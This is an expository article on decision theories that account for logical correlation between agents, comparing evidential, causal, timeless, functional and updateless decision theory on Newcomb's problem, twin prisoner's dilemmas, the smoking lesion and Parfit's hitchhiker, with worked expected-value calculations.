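# Formal decision theories that account for logical correlation with other agents

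## Choices that correlate with other agents' choices

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. In most textbook problems, the agent can treat other agents' behaviour as unaffected by its own choice. That stops working when two agents reason alike, or when one has an accurate model of the other's reasoning, because their choices then tend to match although neither causes the other. This is called logical correlation. Since about 2009, a small group of researchers has proposed decision theories based on it. An agent following one of these theories chooses as if it were settling the output of its own decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted.

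The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put an agent and her psychological twin in separate rooms, with no way to communicate, and have each of them either cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs, in dollars that stand for how much she values each outcome, look like this:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
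| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The twin faces the same choice with the same payoffs, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. One argument favors defecting because it pays the agent $1,000 more whatever the twin does. In the terms of decision theory, defection dominates cooperation. The other argument favors cooperating because twins who think alike will almost certainly act alike, so the realistic outcomes are $1,000,000 each if they cooperate and $1,000 each if they defect. The two arguments differ on what the agent may hold fixed when she imagines choosing differently.

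### What "if" means in expected utility

Both sides accept that a rational agent maximises expected utility. She lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the value of each by the probability that it comes about if she performs the act, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the act, *o* ranges over the outcomes, and U(o) is the value of an outcome. Decision theories disagree about what "if" means.

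Evidential decision theorists read it as ordinary conditional probability, P(o | a), which is the probability of the outcome and the act together divided by the probability of the act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is then the rule:

EDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | ACT = a, OBS = x)

E stands for expected value, V for the utility the agent ends up with, and *x* for whatever she has observed. Under this rule, she should pick the act that would be the best news to learn she had taken. In the twin case, let *q* be her probability that the twin's choice matches hers. Cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000. If she is sure of a match, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000. Cooperating has the higher expected value for any *q* above 0.5005.

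Conditional probability can mislead a decision maker because it measures evidence, and an act can be evidence of an outcome without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is a reason to expect heads on the second but doesn't affect it. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, proposed replacing P(o | a) with the probability of a subjunctive conditional, "if I were to do *a*, then *o* would happen". When an act is only a sign of a good state, he wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for the act. His version also handles mixed cases, such as a smoker who gives equal credence to a causal and a genetic explanation of the link between smoking and cancer. The smoker needs to know how likely smoking is to give him cancer, and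 the raw correlation doesn't separate the two explanations.

Philosophers have since written causal decision theory (CDT) in several ways. The easiest to calculate with comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent's model of the world has two parts: a probability distribution P over a set of variables, and a graph G whose arrows run from causes to effects. Pearl's do-operator changes the model in a fixed sequence. It sets one variable to a chosen value, follows the arrows outward from that variable, recalculates everything downstream, and leaves the rest untouched. Any correlation that reached the variable from upstream disappears, as if someone had cut the arrows pointing into it. The rule becomes:

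CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Under CDT, she should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. No arrow in the causal graph leads from her act to her twin's, so intervening on her act doesn't change the probability *p* that her twin cooperates. Cooperating has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more for any *p*. The CDT agent therefore defects, her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000.

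### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that made this disagreement famous, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

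For an EDT agent, the act is strong evidence about what the predictor did:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box unless she is already certain that she will two-box. In that case, one-boxing has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined.

In the CDT agent's graph, arrows run from her predisposition to both her act and the prediction, the prediction determines what is in box B, and the act and the contents of box B together determine the payoff. Setting the act by intervention cuts the arrow from her predisposition to her act, so the probability *p* that box B is full is the same in both hypotheticals. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both boxes. She can also work out that the predictor foresaw this and that box B is probably empty. Stalnaker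 accepted that consequence and thought that a rational agent who has taken both boxes should bet against finding the million and feel no regret, since acting differently would have changed only the fair betting odds.

Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs as the twins' table, with "predicts one box" in place of "twin cooperates". Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems also share their underlying structure. He describes a prisoner's dilemma by three conditions: I can take or leave a thousand dollars; I may also get a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it; and I get the million if and only if you, the other prisoner, leave your thousand. Newcomb's problem keeps the first two conditions, but in the third the million depends on a prediction that I leave my thousand.

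Lewis closes the gap by removing inessential parts of the Newcomb story. The prediction need not come before my choice, provided my choice has no effect on it. Nobody even needs to make a prediction. It is enough that some process produces a result that could support one, and that the million depends on that result. The best such process is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of me in a replica of my predicament and watches what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It could also be another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

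Even a poor replica can make the two theories disagree. Lewis derives the same threshold as the twin calculation above, with the theories recommending different choices once the agent's average estimate of the replica's reliability exceeds 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. He concludes that Newcomb problems are common in real life, because prisoner's dilemmas are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, who argue that the two puzzles differ significantly. But the twin case clearly has the structure of a Newcomb problem, because the correlation is part of the story.

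Lewis himself would defect and take both boxes, however reliable the replica. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* takes its title from the taunt that one-boxers direct at people like him. Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational and it was already out of reach when they chose. He concluded, with regret, that one-boxers did not have to accept this reply. By the evidential standard, a choice is rational if the agent expects a predictor to reward it richly enough, so a predictor who announced a policy of rewarding whatever EDT counts as irrational would be announcing a contradiction. One-boxers can therefore go on treating their millions as evidence that they chose well, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

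### The smoking lesion, and what a predictor does that a lesion does not

The smoking lesion problem counts against EDT, whose winnings in Newcomb's problem might otherwise seem to settle things in its favour. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

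Suppose in her model smokers have the lesion and abstainers lack it. Her expected utility is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 conditional on smoking and $990,000 conditional on abstaining, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. The EDT agent therefore abstains, even though smoking is a pleasure that could not have hurt her. The CDT agent sees no causal arrow from smoking to cancer, so she counts smoking as adding $1,000 to whatever her prospects already are, and she smokes. Most people agree with the CDT agent, although some philosophers doubt that the case is a fair test of EDT.

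*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) replaces smoking with chewing gum, because readers know that real cigarettes cause cancer and find that hard to set aside. In this version, people with a certain gene tend both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among everyone else, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Chewing is still evidence that a person has the gene, so an agent who chooses whichever action would be the best news about her would avoid gum, even though it would protect her.

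Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who first worked out Stalnaker's proposal in print, held that the two problems have the same structure. On their view, a consistent agent must either one-box and abstain, like the EDT agent, or two-box and smoke, like the CDT agent. Yet the agent who would do best over both problems one-boxes and smokes. She could justify this combination by answering a challenge Nozick posed in 1969. He was inclined to take both boxes, but he asked one-boxers to name a difference between Newcomb's problem and lesion-type cases that would justify following dominance in one but not the other.

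Yudkowsky's first answer is that Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum problem differ by CDT's own standards. A CDT agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the predictor examined her, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would turn down a binding commitment never to chew gum, because it would not change her genes.

The argument is good within its limits, but two-boxers can accept all of it, and many do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to develop a disposition to one-box beforehand but still irrational to one-box when the time comes to choose. Justifying the act as well as the commitment requires an account of why the difference should matter after the predictor has left.

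Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the predictor from the lesion by how each comes to correlate with the agent's choice. An accurate predictor has a model of the agent's reasoning, so something like her decision procedure has already run in that model. They compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which don't affect each other but will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. When the agent imagines reaching a different conclusion, she should therefore imagine the model reaching it too. A lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so when she imagines smoking, she can keep her chance of cancer the same.

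| | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | cooperate | one box | abstain |
| CDT | defect | two boxes | smoke |
| The newer theories | cooperate | one box | smoke |

A causal theorist will object that the box is full or empty whatever the agent chooses, and that an agent who imagines its contents varying with her choice is imagining a power she lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it is also strange to hold the prediction fixed while varying the act, like picturing a working calculator that shows the wrong sum while arithmetic stays the same. The two sides disagree about which hypothetical situations an agent should compare when deciding, not about whether causes run backwards, and the payoffs alone do not settle the disagreement.

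### The people behind the newer theories

From the 1980s, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational agent adopts the dispositions that serve her best and then acts on them, even when a particular act leaves her worse off. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, defended one-boxing in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the web forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai's approach later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Eliezer Yudkowsky replied within the week with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary of ideas he had not yet published in full, whose core instruction begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output". In 2010 he published a long paper on timeless decision theory (TDT). In 2017 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence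 Research Institute, presented functional decision theory (FDT), and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein has worked with Soares to bring it into philosophy journals.

### From a description to an act

A full formalisation would go beyond verdicts on three puzzles and supply a definite procedure that takes a description of a situation and returns an act, without relying on the user's own sense of the right answer. Yudkowsky and Soares give the general form of such a procedure. The agent has a model of the world. For each available act, she alters the model to represent the world in which she performs it and calculates the expected utility of the altered model. She then performs the act with the highest expected utility. The theories differ in what the model contains and in how she alters it.

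EDT needs only a probability distribution, which it conditions on each possible action. This is less simple than it looks, because the distribution has to include the agent's beliefs about what she will do. CDT also needs a causal graph, and Pearl has worked out in detail how to infer one from observation and experiment. The newer theories require information about what else would be different if the agent's decision procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has an account of this to match Pearl's account of causation.

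The gap was already visible in Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that can read its own source code and must return an output. If another program calls the algorithm as a subroutine, the consequences of each output are fairly easy to trace through that program's run. If a program instead contains a different subroutine that always gives the same answers as the algorithm, the choice of output still matters, but seeing this requires a mathematical discovery about the two pieces of code. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would somehow provide the right beliefs. He listed how to build this subroutine as an open problem, along with how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

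The twin case supplies the missing information by stipulating that the prisoners reason alike and know it. An agent outside a thought experiment might have only a record of the other prisoner's past games, or source code in an unfamiliar language. She would need a rule for estimating from that material the probability that the other prisoner cooperates if her own procedure outputs "cooperate".

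## Choosing the output of a function

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) both assume that the agent already has a model of the world that shows what depends on the output of her decision procedure, and they define how she should use it to choose. Both add the output to the model as a separate variable, alongside the physical events that a causal graph already contains. The agent then compares the values this variable could take.

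### Why a calculation needs its own variable

Yudkowsky argues for such variables with a case that involves no decision. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to compute 678 × 987 at the same moment, too far apart for any signal to pass between them. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and trusts them. She has not done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each screen a 50% chance of showing 669,186 and is nearly certain that the screens will match. She might pay $1 for a bet that returns $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186. She should not pay even 10 cents for a bet that returns $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168, although that bet would be worth $25 if the screens were independent.

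An ordinary causal graph cannot represent what she believes. Such graphs obey the Markov condition, which means that once an observer knows a variable's direct causes, only the variable's own effects can help her predict it further. If she knew everything about two dice-rolling machines, she would still be uncertain about each roll, but seeing one result would not help her guess the other. With the calculators, she has inspected every physical cause and still expects the results to match, because her remaining uncertainty is about the arithmetic. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. The observer can learn its value by reading either screen or by doing the multiplication herself.

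The node represents an observer's uncertainty about the output of a computation, which behaves like uncertainty about a shared cause. This does not mean that a number physically acts on the machines. The node must also stand for one fully specified computation, such as 678 × 987, which has the same output wherever anyone computes it. "Multiply" is not specific enough, because its output varies with its inputs.

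### Timeless decision theory

TDT's other addition is to treat the agent's own decision as the output of such a computation. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a mind that runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They put the copy through Newcomb's problem and place the million in box B if the copy takes only that box. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. In the diagram, one node stands for the output of Andy's decision computation. Arrows run from this node to the copy's choice and to Andy's own, and another arrow runs from the copy's choice to box B. Anyone, including Andy, who thinks Andy is 60% likely to take one box should think box B is 60% likely to be full.

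A causal decision theorist who has seen a thousand correct predictions in Newcomb's problem expects the next player who takes one box to find the million. When he plays, however, he cuts his act off from its causes and treats the contents of the box as independent of it. Yudkowsky objects that the theorist is now describing himself with a different graph from the one that worked for everybody else. The theorist can reply that predicting an act and choosing one are different tasks, and that Pearl's method distinguishes them by cutting the arrows from the act's causes to the act. But the objection shows that he needs to justify treating his own case differently.

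A TDT agent works out, for each possible output of her computation, the expected utility of a world in which the computation gives that output everywhere it runs. She then returns the output with the highest expected utility. This applies even if the predictor doesn't run an exact copy of the computation. Gauss supposedly summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one, and he still had to get 5050. A predictor could likewise skip details that make no difference to Andy's decision, such as the colour of the walls.

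Yudkowsky's paper never states the algorithm formally. He put this off because he wanted to add steps related to ratifiability, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's requirement that a choice still look best to someone who is sure of making it. The paper's wording can also be read in two ways. The agent evaluates utility "conditional upon" an output, which suggests conditioning on a logical statement and would make the theory logically evidential. But in Andy's case Yudkowsky uses standard methods for causal counterfactuals, which suggests intervening on a logical variable and makes the theory logically causal.

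### The FDT equation

Yudkowsky and Soares chose intervention when they wrote the procedure down as an equation:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over *a* in A of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = *a*))

- P is the agent's probability distribution. Some of its variables stand for physical facts, such as whether box B is full, and others for the outputs of functions. One might stand for 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336.
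- G is the graph, whose arrows run from each variable to whatever would change with it. They cover logical and mathematical dependence as well as causes.
- *x* is what the agent has observed.
- A is the set of available acts, and "argmax" picks the act *a* for which the expression after it is largest.
- E(V | …) is expected utility, as in the rules for EDT and CDT.
- do(…) is Pearl's operator, as in the rule for CDT.
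- FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲), with the underlines, is the name of a variable inside the agent's model. It stands for the output of this same procedure when it runs on these inputs.

To use the equation, the agent finds the node for her own procedure and sets it to one of the available acts. She then updates every node downstream of it and calculates the expected utility of the result. She repeats this for each act, starting from the original model each time, and performs the act with the highest expected utility.

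CDT's rule has the same form, but the agent intervenes on the variable for her physical act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) summarizes FDT's change as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) says that FDT puts the agent's decision process inside her causal model, while CDT leaves her outside it. The theories also use the observation *x* differently. A CDT agent conditions on it, whereas for an FDT agent it helps determine which node she sets. This difference has further consequences when a predictor also controls what she sees.

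In many ordinary decisions, EDT, CDT and FDT assign each act the same expected utility. This happens when everything that correlates with the agent's act, apart from her own decision procedure, is an effect of that act. The theories can assign different expected utilities when something else, such as a predictor's forecast or a twin's choice, correlates with the act without being its effect.

### How the model refers to the procedure that uses it

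The FDT on the left of the equation is the act that the procedure returns, and the FDT on the right is only a variable name, so the equation isn't circular. The agent can use the name before she knows its value, much as a student can write "let *n* be 6288 + 1048" before doing the addition. Any guess she has about her own decision doesn't affect the calculation, because the intervention replaces it with each act in turn.

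The model can contain such a name, even though the name mentions the whole model and writing both out in full would never end. The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, makes this possible. For any computable way of using a program's text, some program uses its own text in that way.

The usual construction, quining, divides a program into instructions and a block of data that encodes those instructions. When the program runs, it decodes the data to recover the instructions, then copies out the data itself, which completes the program's full text. The program can therefore reproduce its text without containing a complete copy of itself. A world-model can describe itself accurately by the same method, and the construction does not require anyone to know what the program will output.

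### Newcomb's problem and the twins

The FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem has a node for her decision procedure, which replaces the predisposition node in the CDT agent's graph. Arrows run from the procedure node to her act and to the prediction. A separate variable makes the prediction accurate with probability 0.99.

She first sets her procedure's node to "one box". Her act becomes one-boxing, and the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99. She then sets the node to "two boxes", and that probability becomes 0.01.

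An EDT agent reaches the same probabilities by conditioning on her act, so she also calculates expected values of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint her first figure as $999,000.) The procedure therefore returns "one box".

An obvious objection is that the agent should take the extra $1,000 as well, since once she has finished this calculation she is almost sure that she will take one box and 99% sure that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she must evaluate two-boxing the same way as before. She sets the node to "two boxes", and in that hypothetical box B is probably empty. Her confidence that the box is full belongs to the actual world, where her procedure returned "one box". This answer is consistent, but it depends on letting the prediction vary in the hypothetical, which a causal theorist rejects.

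The twins' prisoner's dilemma has an even simpler graph, with arrows from the node for the shared procedure to the agent's act and to her twin's. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both of them cooperate and gives her $1,000,000, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and gives her $1,000, so she cooperates. She doesn't consider the payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000, because no setting of the node produces them.

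The copy can also be unreliable. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The opponent's act has two parents in the graph, the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. The paper's payoffs to the agent are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent still cooperates, but by a narrower margin than with a perfect copy.

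The argument that defection dominates compares the agent's acts while holding the twin's act fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that holding it fixed already assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives. An FDT agent instead holds fixed the relation between the two acts, and on that comparison cooperation does better. Each theory thus has its own notion of dominance, so dominance gives no independent support to either defection or FDT.

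### Subjunctive dependence and mere correlation

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that G represents "subjunctive dependence". When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two calculators working on the same sum are an example. This dependence can hold even if the systems are somewhat unreliable. A cosmic ray could corrupt one of the calculators' displays, but someone who sees the answer on the first can still be fairly sure of the answer on the second.

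Shared history does not fully explain why two calculators give the same answer. Two calculators on Earth probably have common causes, but humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe could have discovered arithmetic independently, and their calculators would also agree.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays. If it had displayed something else, she would have written something else, so what she writes depends on the output both causally and subjunctively. Now suppose that her calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. Someone who knew the colours matched could infer one from the other, but if the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. An FDT agent's graph has no arrow for this kind of correlation, so the agent ignores it when choosing.

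The smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, is a harder test of the distinction. To draw the graph, Yudkowsky and Soares have to say how the lesion influences the choice. They suppose that people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and people without it value smoking at −$1. Because these preferences differ, the graph contains two decision functions, and the lesion determines which one controls the agent's act. The agent cannot tell by introspection which one she is running.

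Take the agent who does have the lesion. Let *p* be her probability that she has it, and *q* her probability that the other function would output "smoke". No arrow runs from either function to the lesion or the cancer, so *p* is the same whichever output she considers. Survival is worth $1,000,000 and has a 1% chance with the lesion and a 99% chance without it. Using the preferences she actually has, she gets:

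- Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- Abstain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

She smokes because smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, the value of a cigarette multiplied by the chance that this function is in control.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers give up the dilemma because it requires an agent who is ignorant of her own desires. Comparing it with Newcomb's problem is still useful. The EDT agent's probabilities for one problem also fit the other if "predisposition" is renamed "lesion" and "prediction" is renamed "cancer". Probabilities of this kind therefore cannot explain why an FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the dilemma. She does so because the graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from her procedure to the prediction, while the graph for the dilemma has no arrow from her procedure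 to the cancer.

### Two attempts to do without the graph

A simpler theory would not need G. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch one that replaces "do" with an operator called "true":

FDT*(P, x) = argmax over *a* in A of E(V | true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = *a*))

The operator would take any logical sentence and revise P to represent a scenario in which the sentence holds. It would work even for problems that were open when the paper appeared, giving, for example, the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. An agent with this operator could work out the consequences of each output from her probabilities alone.

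Yudkowsky and Soares abandoned the operator because nobody knew how to define it. A function has only one output on a given input, so if the agent's procedure returns "one box", then "it returns two boxes" is logically impossible. A definition of the operator would have to specify which other facts change when we suppose that the impossible sentence is true. (A conditional that starts from an impossibility is called a counterpossible.) They also couldn't condition P on the sentence, because they had no definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences. They therefore made the dependency graph an input, as it is in CDT. Pearl's operator works on a given graph without any theory of what makes one logical fact depend on another.

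They also considered a variant, FDT′, that avoids the impossible question. An agent using FDT′ asks what would happen if she used a different function, rather than what would happen if her own function had a different output. Her actual function, *d*, goes through a list of alternatives that doesn't include *d* itself, estimates how well she would do with each of them in place of *d*, and copies the act of the best one. This looks like an improvement, since there is nothing contradictory about a person having had a different way of making decisions.

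Newcomb's problem shows why it fails. Suppose one function on the list always takes one box and another always takes both. The predictor modelled *d*, the function the agent really has. If she imagines replacing only her own function, the prediction about *d* and the contents of box B don't change, so the two-boxing function comes out $1,000 ahead, as in CDT. To get the intended answer, she must imagine that every predictor of *d* predicted as if *d* behaved like the function she is considering. She is then imagining *d* with an output it does not have, which FDT′ was supposed to avoid.

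Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs much less than a general theory. It mainly needs answers to questions like "How would this predictor's prediction change?", which people handle fairly well. Yudkowsky had earlier observed that an agent who is still deliberating does not yet know which of her imagined outputs are impossible. These points make it plausible that workable methods exist, but they don't supply a definition, and human skill could rest on rules of thumb that fail in unfamiliar cases.

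### Where the graph comes from

In each of the worked cases, a person read a story and drew the graph. The graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the agent's procedure to the prediction, because the predictor models the agent, while the graph for the lesion problem has no arrow from the procedure to the cancer, because the cancer is a disease. We can calculate what follows from these arrows, but the calculations can't establish that the arrows are right.

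Soares and Fallenstein explain that an agent drawing the graph herself would have to simplify a detailed description of the world until her algorithm appears as a single node. She would then have to recognise every physical process that runs the algorithm, including the other player's program, which someone might have deliberately scrambled. (CDT has a milder form of this problem, because it requires the agent's act to be a single node, which is awkward for an agent spread over several machines.) She would also need to know how a change in her algorithm's output affects other algorithms. Dai's example was a program that always agrees with hers without calling it, and Soares and Fallenstein add agents that act on a rough model of her.

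Yudkowsky had encountered the same problem with imperfect predictors. He drew an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attached an error rate, because changing Andy's computation would change the prediction but not the other way round. He called this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspected that networks of this type were the wrong way to represent how mathematical propositions bear on one another. Soares and Levinstein also concede that a full specification of FDT needs both an account of logical counterfactuals and a measure of how similar two algorithms are.

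Pearl's methods for finding causal arrows do not transfer easily to logical dependence. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure can assign it by coin toss and compare the results, but no experiment can make a fixed function return a different value on the same input. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes explicit that the equation nevertheless requires an FDT agent to know what would follow from interventions on logical variables, and that "something like a formal theory of logical causality" would have to provide this knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares call inferring subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they leave open whether Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution.

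## Choosing a policy before observing anything

In Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent needs beliefs about what would follow from each of her possible outputs, but she forms them without a dependency graph. In most decision theories, an agent updates her probabilities on what she observes and then chooses an act. A UDT agent instead keeps her prior, the probabilities she held before observing anything, and chooses the response to her observation that she would have wanted to commit to in advance.

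### One output at a time

The agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* cares about how a list of programs will run, because any of them might describe the universe she is in. Some of these programs call her decision algorithm. When she receives an input, which contains all her memories and sensory data, she considers each output she could return and estimates how the programs would then run. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for this rule, which is now known as UDT 1.0:

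On input *X*, return the *Y* that maximises Σ M(*X*, *Y*, *H*) × U(*H*)

*H* is a possible history of all the programs together, and U(*H*) is its value to the agent. M(*X*, *Y*, *H*) is the probability that *H* would be the actual history if the algorithm returned *Y* on input *X*. M is Dai's "mathematical intuition", and McAllister does not specify how to compute it.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the rule more compactly. With the symbols from the EDT formula, it becomes:

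UDT 1.0: on observing *x*, choose the *a* that maximises E(V | POLICY(*x*) = *a*)

POLICY(*x*) is the agent's name for what she does on observing *x*, and E is the expected value under her prior. EDT conditions on both the observation and the act, whereas a UDT agent uses the observation only to identify which of her outputs she is choosing.

In ordinary problems, an agent who never updates behaves as if she had updated. When she chooses an output for a given input, she can ignore programs that never give her that input and don't depend logically on what she would do with it. Those programs run the same way whatever she returns, so they add the same amount to the total for every output. In Dai's example, balls are drawn one by one, without replacement, from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and she gets a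 score that rewards accurate probabilities. If the only ball so far was red, the output with the best average score is 4/9, which is also the probability a Bayesian would reach by updating.

### Why the agent needs a whole policy

An agent that follows UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, gives a simple example. An experimenter flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two choices differ.

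Suppose the coin lands heads. Under UDT 1.0, the agent chooses only her output for heads and has beliefs about her output for tails. Let *r* be her prior probability that she would pick $20 on tails, and suppose she treats the two outputs as independent. Picking $20 is worth *r* × $20, and picking $10 is worth (1 − *r*) × $10, so she picks $10 whenever *r* is below one third. If she has the same doubts about her output for heads, she also picks $10 on tails, so her pessimism is accurate and she gets $10 when she could have had $20. She would pick $20 if she were sure that her two outputs matched, but UDT 1.0 does not guarantee that her prior contains that belief.

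Dai corrected the rule in 2010, and the new version became UDT 1.1:

UDT 1.1: find the policy π that maximises E(V | POLICY = π), then on observing *x* perform π(*x*)

In McAllister's notation, the agent picks the input-output mapping *f* that maximises Σ M(*f*, *H*) × U(*H*). She can do this calculation before receiving any input, and afterwards she only has to look up her response. The coin example has four policies. Picking $20 on both results is worth $20, picking $10 on both is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. She therefore picks $20 however the coin lands.

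Demski and colleagues describe a similar failure involving memory loss. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again after being told that this is her second turn. She gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.0 agent who expects her other self to press red will press red too. This happens because the two turns look different to her, so they count as separate inputs and she chooses an output for each. If they looked the same, one output would apply to both, and she would press green.

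FDT's equation also sets one output at a time, so it has the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares whole policies, and that the difference matters in some multi-agent problems. Comparing policies can require a lot of computation, since two acts and only twenty possible observations already give more than a million policies. Demski and colleagues think it is unrealistic to build a powerful agent that settles every response in one enormous computation.

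### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without seeing what the predictor did. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a harder case. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

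Once in the city, a CDT agent keeps her money, because paying can no longer get her anything. An EDT agent keeps it too, because she already knows she is safe, and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there.

An updateless agent evaluates paying as if she were still in the desert. If the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her and the driver is wrong 1% of the time about both payers and non-payers, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. A policy of refusing is worth only 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so she pays.

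Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are now transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares match the two problems feature by feature:

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|
| The driver predicts whether the agent will pay in the city | The predictor predicts whether the agent will take one box on seeing both full |
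| A rescue is worth $1,000,000 | A full box B is worth $1,000,000 |
| Paying costs $1,000 | Leaving box A costs $1,000 |

Suppose the agent sees two full boxes. CDT and EDT agents both condition on this, compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and take both boxes. An FDT agent's graph has one node for her procedure's output when she sees box B full and another for its output when she sees it empty. The prediction determines which of the two outputs she acts on. When she sees that box B is full, she sets the first node, but she does not raise the probability that box B is full to 1.

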